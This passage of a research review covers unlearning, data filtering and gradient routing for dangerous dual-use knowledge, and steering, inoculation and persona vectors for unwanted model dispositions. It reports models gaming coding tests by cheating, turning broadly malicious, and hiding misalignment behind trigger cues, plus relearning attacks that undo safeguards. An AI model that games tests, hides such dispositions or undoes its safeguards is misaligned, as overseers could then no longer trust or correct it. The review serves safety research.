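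They did not test artists' styles. *Erased but Recoverable* tested Van Gogh's, and reports trade-offs between suppressing the style, keeping it suppressed and preserving the quality of other pictures, similar to those for guns. Its method, SHACE, leaves unchanged the parts of the network that change least in ordinary fine-tuning and erases the concept by changing the rest. With SHACE, prompts for guns produced them only 6% of the time after the training on dogs. The paper says that neither SHACE nor any similar method can guarantee resistance to training on the erased concept itself.

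Gao and colleagues tried to make that kind of training self-defeating by preparing the model so that relearning an erased concept would damage the related concepts it had kept. In their examples, Kinkade's and McKernan's styles did not return. The protection was weaker when they measured it on nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4. After the longest retraining on a varied set of explicit pictures, 13% to 49% of the protected models' pictures contained nudity, depending on the erasure method, compared with 23% to 56% of the unprotected models' pictures.

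This defence is designed for the case where a removed concept can be rebuilt from its ingredients, and it works by disrupting those ingredients. When the researchers retrained one protected model on nudity and prompted it for a woman, it at first drew nothing human, and later drew women badly. Retraining on harmless pictures did not have this effect. The ingredients therefore stay usable until somebody tries to put the removed concept back.

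## What this implies for removing dangerous knowledge

Some knowledge is dual-use, meaning it has both harmless and harmful uses. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of vaccine manufacture, which draws on some of the same knowledge as biological weapons. Removing the dangerous part poses much the same problem as removing a style, because the ingredients of both have other uses.

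How closely dangerous knowledge resembles a style depends on the knowledge. The combination of a particular safe is an isolated fact, which a model could lose without getting worse at anything else. Opening safes without the combination takes know-how, most of which is ordinary mechanics that an honest locksmith also uses. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) similarly describes dangerous science as sharing vocabulary, concepts and causal structures with harmless science. *ConceptGuard* (2026) defines a dual-use concept as one that is not harmful in itself but can serve harmful purposes in some contexts. If the harm lies entirely in how the knowledge is used, the model contains no separate body of harmful knowledge to remove.

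Know-how should in one respect be easier to remove than a style, because a procedure may fail if one step is missing. Readers can still recognise Hemingway's style even when several of his habits are missing. A developer may therefore need to remove only one ingredient, provided that it is necessary, hard to find elsewhere and of little use for anything else.

### Unlearning after training

In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) used similar reasoning to build the standard test of dangerous knowledge. Experts wrote its original 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, at a cost of more than $200,000. The version described in *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) has about 3,670. To avoid publishing anything seriously hazardous, the experts asked about precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge. A model that scores badly therefore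 probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but a high score doesn't show that a model can put the pieces together.

The same paper introduced an unlearning method, CUT, which fine-tunes a model to minimise

‖M(x) − (M₀(x) + c·h)‖² + α‖M(y) − M₀(y)‖²

where M₀ gives the original model's activations, M gives the edited model's, x is a dangerous text and y is a harmless one. The first term pushes the activations for dangerous texts in the direction h, which runs from how the model represents being an expert in a subject to how it represents being a novice. The second term holds the activations for harmless texts in place, and c and α set the strengths. A later variant, RMU, pushes the activations for dangerous texts towards a random vector instead, and has become the usual method for others to beat.

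The table shows the percentage of questions that two models answered correctly. Guessing would score 25.

| Model | Dangerous biology | Dangerous cybersecurity | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 65.5 | 42.9 | 58.5 |
| Zephyr-7B after CUT | 29.3 | 24.9 | 57.0 |
| Yi-34B | 76.3 | 45.8 | 72.9 |
| Yi-34B after CUT | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.0 |

Most of the harm doesn't show in the average score for general knowledge. Zephyr kept its knowledge of college biology and computer science but lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. With this method, the two sets of texts determine the boundary between what is removed and what is kept, and the harmless set was general Wikipedia text. Li and colleagues had also collected harmless texts on biology and computing, which would have marked the boundary more precisely. But CUT worked better without them, because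 training on texts so close to the target tended to restore the removed knowledge. Similarly, when Amara and colleagues removed cats from an image generator while protecting tigers and panthers, the cats came back.

At first, CUT seemed to meet both the prompting and reading standards, at least against two kinds of attack. Prompt optimisation broke the original Yi model's refusals in fewer than 50 steps, but after 2,500 steps it had produced only gibberish from the edited model. Simple classifiers that read the edited model's activations did barely better than chance at finding the answers.

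Relearning tests gave a different result for RMU. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, used RMU to try to remove biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia, then retrained the model on biology until it predicted biology text as well as an ordinary model. This took 13 million tokens (words or pieces of words), about a tenth of the roughly 137 million tokens of biology that the ordinary model had originally learned from. Models that had never seen the biology articles needed 85 to 92 million, roughly two-thirds of the original amount, so RMU had evidently hidden most of the biology without removing it.

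Newer methods have reduced these problems but not solved them. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports that an addition called MCU leaves less to recover, even when the models compared had forgotten equally well before relearning. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) addresses the boundary between dangerous and harmless knowledge. It uses harmless questions closely matched to the dangerous ones to find the directions in the activations that the model should keep. But *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known unlearning methods and found that none could prevent relearning once the attacker had tried enough training settings.

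### Filtering the training data

A developer can instead leave dangerous documents out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* for language models with 6.9 billion parameters. Their filter first searches each document for terms that are fairly specific to dangerous biology, using a list of about 6,000, according to EleutherAI. A document with at least two of these terms goes to a classifier, which decides whether to discard it. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and discarded every document with at least two listed terms, removing 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training.

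Dangerous documents share vocabulary with harmless ones, which makes the boundary between them imprecise. According to Shilov and colleagues, the classifier can catch 98% of the dangerous documents only if more than half of the documents it flags are not dangerous.

The filtered models scored at about chance on a version of the WMDP biology test that hid the answer choices, and their general abilities hardly changed. The tests of general ability included school and college biology but left out virology and medical genetics, which overlapped too much with the dangerous material. Leaving them out was a reasonable way to separate the two measurements, but the results therefore provide little evidence about the harmless subjects most at risk, such as the virology that Zephyr lost.

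O'Brien and colleagues also found that the original test is flawed, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on its biology questions. Zephyr scored 29.3% after CUT, which is worse than someone who knows no biology could do with that strategy. Together with the gibberish, this suggests that CUT disrupted how the model answered such questions and did not just remove its knowledge.

The filtered models still resisted relearning the dangerous knowledge after 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text did not bring the knowledge back in the filtered models either. It did quickly undo circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's activations for dangerous text, so circuit breaking had evidently left the knowledge in place.

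The first results from a large AI company were more modest. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's test of a filter that removes information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data. The filter lowered a model's WMDP score from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on tests of science, mathematics, code or prose. This removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing, but that advantage was already small. When the filter was too aggressive, it did the most damage to harmless chemistry and biology.

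OpenAI filtered the training data for its downloadable gpt-oss models and, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card* reports that the larger model stayed below the company's "High" risk threshold for biology and chemistry even after OpenAI fine-tuned it for harm. The test did not include an unfiltered version of the model for comparison, so it is unclear how much the filtering contributed to this result.

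### Smaller units and negative examples

A finer filter can spare more of the harmless material. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and biology as the related subject to preserve. A classifier labelled each token in context, since "virus" can mean an illness or malicious software, and the filter replaced the medical tokens with a blank.

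For the same loss of medical knowledge, this method damaged knowledge of biology less than filtering documents did. In the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scores fell to about chance on two medical exams, fell slightly in biology and did not change in other subjects. The model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. For document filtering, the figure was about one-thirtieth.

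*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) kept some of the discarded documents as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the method takes one step of gradient ascent, which makes the model worse at predicting medical text. When developers apply gradient ascent to a finished model, it mostly suppresses knowledge. The table shows the results for a model with about a billion parameters. The first two columns show how much worse it was than an unfiltered model at predicting correct answers. The last shows how many tokens of medical articles it needed to catch up at predicting such articles.

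| Method | Medicine | Biology | Tokens to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.15 million |
| Document filtering with negative examples | 4.09 | 0.59 | 2.09 million |

RMU removed the most medical knowledge, but the model recovered it almost as quickly as if RMU had never been applied. The size of the initial loss is therefore a poor guide to how long the loss will last. Negative examples were much better at limiting relearning, and they were also the most selective. With them, the model lost 0.14 points in biology for each point it lost in medicine, compared with 0.24 to 0.35 for the other methods.

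These amounts of text are tiny, however. Two million tokens is about 0.01% of what this model trained on, or roughly two dozen novels, and the delay from document filtering alone was about one novel. Some of that training may have taught the model how medical articles are written instead of teaching it medicine. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the training and tested the models on medical questions, the model with negative examples eventually did no worse than the one with token filtering.

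The size of the benefit also varies between experiments. Rathi and Radford's figures imply that token filtering makes relearning nearly nine times as hard as document filtering does, whereas Glarou and Jaggi found a factor of about two. Both teams used small models and a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, so neither figure reliably predicts the benefit for a leading model that has it.

### Confining knowledge to removable parts

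A third approach is to let the model learn the dangerous material, but only in a part that developers can remove. For each text, training computes a change to every weight. Gradient routing, which Cloud and others introduced in 2024, blocks some of those changes depending on the text's subject. Wybitul and colleagues used a similar training method when they varied how separate biology was from other subjects.

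Shilov and colleagues tested a version called selective gradient masking. In each layer of a model with 254 million parameters, they reserved about 3% of the attention heads and 1.6% of the other units for biology. The method has four steps:

1. When a text carries a biology label, change only the reserved part.
2. For a sample of texts on other subjects, switch the reserved part off, so that the rest of the model learns to work without it.
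3. Train on all other texts as usual.
4. At the end, set the reserved weights to zero.

Masking left less biology in the model than filtering did, even when a stricter filter also discarded articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The masked model had more knowledge of those neighbouring subjects than the strictly filtered model, but less than a model whose filter discarded only biology. Its general knowledge was slightly worse, equivalent to training with 5 or 6% less computing power. It needed 92 million tokens to relearn biology, the same number as the strictly filtered model. So by the most demanding of the four standards, the masked model had about as little knowledge of biology as a model trained on hardly any.

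The masked model did well partly because labels do not have to define the whole boundary between what to remove and what to keep. Once the reserved part of the model has begun to specialise, it also tends to absorb relevant material from unlabelled texts. In another experiment, Shilov and colleagues removed Spanish from a bilingual model and deliberately left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. The rest of the model learned only as much from them as an ordinary model would from about one million tokens. But Spanish and English are much easier to tell apart than harmful and harmless virology.

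Roland and colleagues built a model with four removable modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A developer could switch on any combination of them, for example giving vaccine researchers the virology module and withholding it from everyone else. When the training data was fully labeled, the model matched models trained separately on filtered data, using about a fifth of the training compute.

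When half the labels were missing, the modules worked clearly better than filtering. With its modules off, the model predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model did after 60% of its training, compared with 85% for filtering. Even the lower figure is high partly because much of what helps a small model predict a virology paper is ordinary English. In larger models, up to 5 billion parameters, removal became more complete and performance on other subjects still fell only slightly.

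*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) extends the technique to a model with 32 billion parameters, but applies it to behaviour rather than knowledge. Roland and colleagues do not expect modules to solve the boundary problem. Where dangerous and desired abilities overlap substantially, they write, "clean separation may be impossible regardless of method". The κ bound is an attempt to express the same worry as a formula, but the worry doesn't depend on that formula being right.

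### Working out what was withheld

Removing every explicit statement of a fact from the training data may still leave enough hints for a model to infer it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements of the distance or direction between "City 50337" and known cities, all at least 2,000 kilometres away. None of the statements named the city. Afterwards, the model could often say that it was Paris and answer questions about its country and food, without writing out any reasoning. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the tasks that both were tested on, but both were unreliable. In another task, GPT-3.5 failed to work out some simple mathematical functions from examples.

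This shows that models can combine evidence scattered across many documents, but Paris was easy to infer because the model had already learned a great deal about it and only had to connect it with a new label. A developer who removes the name of a dangerous thing but leaves its description should expect the model to make the connection. Inferring something that no document describes is much harder.

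Later work has found related abilities. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) recounts that a model trained on descriptions of a fictional chatbot that speaks German replied in German when asked to play that chatbot. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models also use facts from earlier training to interpret examples they see later. Models can also learn a skill from fragments. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2 picked up basic French from short quotations in its English training documents. Models trained on biological data raise a similar concern, and Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes tests for whether dangerous knowledge persists in them after filtering.

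A strong model might also derive withheld knowledge from what it still knows. That should be easiest in mathematics, because a proof requires only reasoning. Practical know-how often depends on experimental results, which a model can't always deduce.

A user can also supply the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions about biological threats, meant to be easy for a non-expert given an accompanying abstract. With the abstract in the prompt, the filtered models did well. We would expect this from the recipe argument, since filtering had left the models' reading ability and general knowledge of biology intact. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the abstracts, but it did so by damaging an ingredient, the ability to read about biology. It failed when the attacker also fine-tuned the model.

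Dangerous knowledge that a user supplies to the model is less of a problem because, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, someone who already has the right document needs the model less. The model could still help by explaining the document or combining it with others, and that help will become more useful as models improve. Because models can use knowledge supplied to them, a developer could also keep dual-use knowledge in a separate database and let only trusted users' models consult it.

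### Whether removal is worth it

The case for removing dangerous knowledge is that it makes misuse harder. An attacker who wants to retrain a filtered model needs suitable text as well as computing power. Based on the cost of making WMDP, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that collecting this text could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take considerable expertise. They concede that 300 million tokens is not much training, but an amateur may be unable to collect even that much text. The protection also doesn't depend on the model detecting malicious requests.

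Removal also works alongside other safeguards. Filtering combined with circuit breaking resisted some attacks better than either did alone. Rathi and Radford found that filtering out knowledge need not make a model harder to control. After they trained their token-filtered model to refuse medical questions, it refused them about twice as often as an unfiltered one, and refused other questions no more often. A company that keeps its weights private can add monitoring and restrict fine-tuning. Once the weights are public, it can no longer enforce either, so any resistance must be built into the model.

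The case against removal is that it can give false assurance, as Bogen and colleagues' example of Mickey Mouse in CommonCanvas showed. Barez and others (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that a model may combine harmless information for harmful purposes. Testing the model on each piece of information separately could miss this.

Routine changes to a model can undo some removals. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) found that existing unlearning methods fail when developers compress a model to four bits per weight, a common way to run it on cheaper hardware. The paper warns anyone who relies on unlearning for safety certification about this failure. An unlearned model can also look safe because it answers wrongly, but *Mark, Don't Erase* cautions that the wrong answers may still contain usable hazardous information. It proposes leaving the knowledge in place and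 training the model to recognise and refuse dangerous questions. This avoids damaging neighbouring subjects, but developers can no longer claim to have removed the knowledge.

Outsiders often cannot check a company's claim that it has removed dangerous knowledge from a model. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025) that AI companies could filter such knowledge out of their training data but are "incredibly secretive" about whether they do. A claim of removal would be easier to trust if the company reported how much further training brought the knowledge back, how the model compared with one of the same size trained on filtered data, and how well it still handled the most closely related harmless subjects.

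Both cases can be right, because they concern different kinds of knowledge and different attackers. Removal adds little protection against someone who can find the same knowledge in a textbook, and it may considerably hinder students and researchers. It is more valuable when the knowledge is rare, the model cannot easily infer it, and an attacker would need experts to supply it. Such knowledge is more like the combination of a safe than a style, and a developer can probably remove it with much less harm to everything else.

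## What this implies for removing unwanted behaviour

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations, such as flattering or deceiving people. Dispositions resemble styles in some ways. No single feature makes an answer flattering, since praise, agreement and a warm tone also occur in honest answers. To deceive someone, a model has to know what is true and what the person believes, but a good teacher or fraud investigator needs to know this too. Unlike a dangerous procedure, deceit therefore has no obvious step that a developer could remove without harming honest work.

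Dispositions look easier to remove than styles because developers don't need to remove the underlying ability. Rutkowski and the novelists object to a model's ability to imitate them, whereas developers mostly object to a model lying when nobody has asked it to. Developers still want the model to write a lying character in a novel and to spot a lie in someone's email. In Wollheim's terms, they want to remove the disposition and keep the rules and resources. Their success depends on whether the disposition is separate from those abilities inside the model.

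### Narrow training and broad malice

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws and did not mention them. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of the original model's answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, as were 6% of its answers to 48 questions fixed in advance. Most of the broad change disappeared when the users in the training data asked for insecure code for a security course, although the code was nearly identical. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of character who would write insecure code without being asked.

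In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for that character inside the model. They first showed that training on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance has the same effect as training on insecure code. GPT-4o trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare the model before and after training, and took the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. They added each one to the original model's activations to see whether it caused misalignment, and kept the ten with the strongest effect.

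The strongest of the ten features was a "toxic persona" feature, which responds to the speech of morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original model malicious, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. Most of the other nine correspond to ways of writing, including sarcastic advice, satire, understatement and scathing reviews. Malice in this model therefore seems to consist partly of styles, and removing all ten features would probably make the model worse at satire.

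*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) replicated the main result in four models with public weights. One feature made 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning that model on bad advice. Randomly chosen features had almost no effect. In a search of a million web pages, some of the harmful features responded to text about villains and domination, but the sarcasm features responded to a mocking tone on all sorts of subjects.

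Nadaf compared dispositions with styles. He had a model read the same answers twice, once after being told the speaker was reckless and once after being told the speaker was careful. The answers were identical, so the difference in activations reflected only who the model had been told was speaking. He did this for four subjects, and repeated it with contrasts of style, such as formal against casual. On a scale where 1 means complete overlap, the directions for recklessness in different subjects overlapped by 0.51, and those for style by 0.80. So a general style can have a more consistent direction than a disposition. The shared directions for recklessness and for style overlapped by 0.18, which is far above chance but leaves most of the disposition outside the style. These styles were broad registers, however, and an individual author's style may need several directions, as Tran and colleagues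 found.

### Persona vectors

Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025 in work with Anthropic, find such a direction from a plain description of a trait. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes the central calculation, which is the same as for a style vector. For flattery, the procedure is roughly as follows:

1. Write pairs of opposing instructions, one telling the model to flatter the user and the other telling it to be candid.
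2. Have the model answer the same questions under both.
3. Average the activations at a chosen layer over each set of answers.
4. Subtract the candid average from the flattering one.

Steering with the result makes the model more flattering, and subtracting it makes the model less so.

Developers can subtract the flattery vector whenever the model runs, or they can use it during fine-tuning, in what the researchers call preventative steering. They add the vector while fine-tuning the model on data that might teach it to flatter, then stop adding it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the flattery found in the data, fine-tuning does less to build it into the weights.

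*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) tested both uses on three models, for flattery and for hallucination (making up facts). Subtracting the vector from the original models pushed each trait below 6%. The answers mostly stayed coherent, but one model's coherence fell to 40% when it was steered strongly against hallucination. Preventative steering had a weaker effect. Fine-tuning on data that showed the traits raised them to between 89% and 100%, and even the strongest preventative steering left hallucination at 70% or more in every model. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of general knowledge, varied by at most 2.1 percentage points as the steering strength changed.

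Steering also had a large side effect that did not show up in MMLU scores. In one model, preventative steering against hallucination cut the success rate of attempts to obtain harmful answers from 72.3% to 4.4%. In all three models, most of the change in this success rate happened while hallucination was still above 96%, so the vector affected refusals much more than the trait it was meant to control. This side effect is welcome, and it may partly reverse damage from the fine-tuning data, which had made the models much more compliant. But steering against flattery raised the success rate in one model from 8.2% to 11.9%.

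Traits also overlap. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that steering a model to be more nervous raised its nervousness score by 83.8 points and its carelessness score by 15.4. The steering was fairly selective, but a developer would notice the added carelessness only by measuring it separately. For deceit, the obvious ingredient to measure is the ability to recognise lies, but researchers do not yet seem to have tested whether steering a model away from deceit harms that ability.

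### A trait hidden in lists of numbers

Filtering the training data may not keep out a disposition, because a trait can pass through data that contain no visible trace of it. Alex Cloud and colleagues showed this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything else and fine-tune a "student" copy of the same model on the remaining lists. The student then often names the cat when asked for its favourite animal.

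Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. A simplified version goes as follows. Suppose that the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting weights by a small amount d, and let J be the matrix that converts small changes in the weights into changes in the output for a given prompt. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jd. One training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJd, where η is the step size, and

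d · (ηJᵀJd) = η‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

The student's weights therefore never move against the teacher's change, and they move partly towards it whenever the two outputs differ. This holds whatever the prompt is about, so even lists of numbers are enough. If the student started from different weights, it would have a different J, and its weights could move against the teacher's change.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) gives a more specific account. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations in one main direction, which slightly changes the numbers it produces. The student learns a similar shift because that helps it predict those numbers. Removing this direction from the teacher eliminated nearly all of the transfer. Another model represents cats differently, so the same shift would change its numbers in different ways.

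A student model trained on number lists from a teacher steered towards Shakespearean or pirate speech began to write that way too. The numbers can't have taught it Elizabethan English, so it must have learned that earlier. Training on them only made it more likely to use a style it already knew. In this experiment, at least, the model's tendency to use a style was separate from its ability to do so.

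Later experiments have given mixed results on how general the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it only when they trained a small adapter, not when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended heavily on context. With one adapter size, a student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when given the instructions used in training, but in only 12.9% when given no instructions, compared with 8.9% before training.

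*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) did find transfer after training all the weights of a small model. It also found much weaker transfer between models that did not share starting weights. The table, which covers versions of one small model, shows how often a student preferred the target animal more strongly than every comparison student did, and by how many percentage points the preference typically rose in those cases.

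| Teacher and student | Share of students | Median rise |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

They also replaced the teacher's lists with random ones that matched only how often the teacher used each number. In this family of models, the random lists produced 40 to 92% of the original transfer. As in the stylometry of Hamilton's prose, the lists differed from others mainly in how often common items appeared, which no filter that inspects one item at a time would catch. In another family, the random lists kept only 5 to 36% of the transfer, so the order of the numbers or their relation to the prompt must matter too.

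### Keeping a skill without acquiring the trait

Training data often teach a useful skill and an unwanted trait together. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) proposed keeping only the skill by asking for the trait during training. In their first demonstration, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. They added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to each training example, and removed it after training. The model then answered in English, still often in capitals. Their explanation is that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training does little to change how the model behaves in general.

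Inoculation also works on malice. When the insecure-code training data included the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant", the model learned to write insecure code but showed almost no broad misalignment, so a model can learn a narrow behaviour without the disposition that usually comes with it. The separation isn't always complete. Inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish, for example, also made it somewhat worse at learning to use capitals.

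Replication attempts have had mixed results. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained models by trial and error on coding problems where they could pass the tests by cheating. Models that learned to cheat became broadly misaligned, but those trained with an instruction saying cheating was acceptable were about as well behaved as models that never cheated. Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit in the models they tested.

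Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate a model in advance by training it on about 56,000 documents that described cheating of this kind as helpful to developers. The model came to endorse that view, even under hostile questioning. But after learning to cheat, it was more misaligned (scoring 0.37 to 0.55) than models that had never seen the documents (0.25 to 0.36). A model's stated views are therefore a poor predictor of what it will learn from later training.

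### Misalignment that waits for a cue

The most serious evidence against clean removal comes from *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When the researchers asked for answers as Python strings, which resembled the training code, 25% were misaligned. With only 20% insecure code, 22.3% of the answers in this format were still misaligned.

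Inoculation can leave similar triggers. In another experiment, training data led GPT-4.1 to take on the persona of Hitler. Some models were inoculated with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Without inoculation, the model identified itself as Hitler 31% of the time. Most of the inoculated models almost never did so under ordinary conditions, but did so nearly every time when the instruction was restored. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the persona back at substantial rates. The results varied a lot between training runs, and a differently worded inoculation left far fewer triggers.

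*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites the possibility that, if every training example carries the same instruction, the model learns to show any of the traits in the data only when that instruction, or something like it, is present. Part of the apparent removal would then come from testing the model without the instruction. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) supports this, reporting that the prompts that best revive a trait are those whose activations most resemble those of the inoculation instruction.

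Changes to training can reduce the problem. When GPT-4.1 was trained on its own answers instead of another model's, the harmless-looking prompts used by Dubiński and colleagues no longer triggered misalignment, though the exact inoculation instruction still did in 11.6% of answers. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) describes a more selective version of inoculation that leaked less of the unwanted trait than the standard version in all 36 comparisons.

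### A compact switch or a compact disposition

These results could mean that a disposition is diffuse in a model's outputs but compact inside it, so developers can remove it cleanly. They could also mean that the compact part is more like a switch that controls whether the model shows the disposition, and that everything the disposition needs is still there when the switch is off.

Subtracting one average from another always produces a single vector, however complicated the difference between the two sets of answers, so the existence of a persona vector does not favour either reading. The effects of changing that vector are better evidence. The strongest support for the first reading comes from Nadaf, who removed a small set of directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, and the answers became more coherent. Removing the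 same number of random directions made no difference. Wang and colleagues brought a misaligned GPT-4o almost back to normal with about 120 examples of secure code, which also fits this reading.

But Nadaf's intervention also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data. It may have blocked all bad advice instead of separating the advice from the malice, which inoculation does better. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, good health advice realigned the model almost as well as secure code did, but left it more likely to write insecure code, so some of the repair was evidently suppression.

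Two of Nadaf's other results support the second reading more directly. When he added the directions to a model that had no bad training, up to 45.4% of its answers became misaligned, so the model already had what it needed to act maliciously. All three of his methods for removing the disposition from the weights of misaligned models also failed. After the most precise edit, about 97% of the pattern that carried the disposition formed again in the space he had cleared. These results all come from one model with 14 billion parameters, and larger models may differ.

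*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) adds that failing to find a direction does not show that a disposition is absent. When the standard procedure could not extract a persona vector, one taken from a related fine-tuned model sometimes worked.

The second reading is therefore the better fit for a model that already has the disposition, while the first has some support when developers intervene during training. This is less discouraging than it would be for an artist's style, because a developer who wants the model to understand lies has no reason to remove everything that lying requires. A reliable switch would be enough. Dubiński and colleagues' results show that current switches are not reliable, because a harmless request can turn the behaviour back on. Anyone who has the weights can also turn it back on deliberately, and needs little information to do so, since a direction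 at one layer of Nadaf's model consists of only 5,120 numbers.
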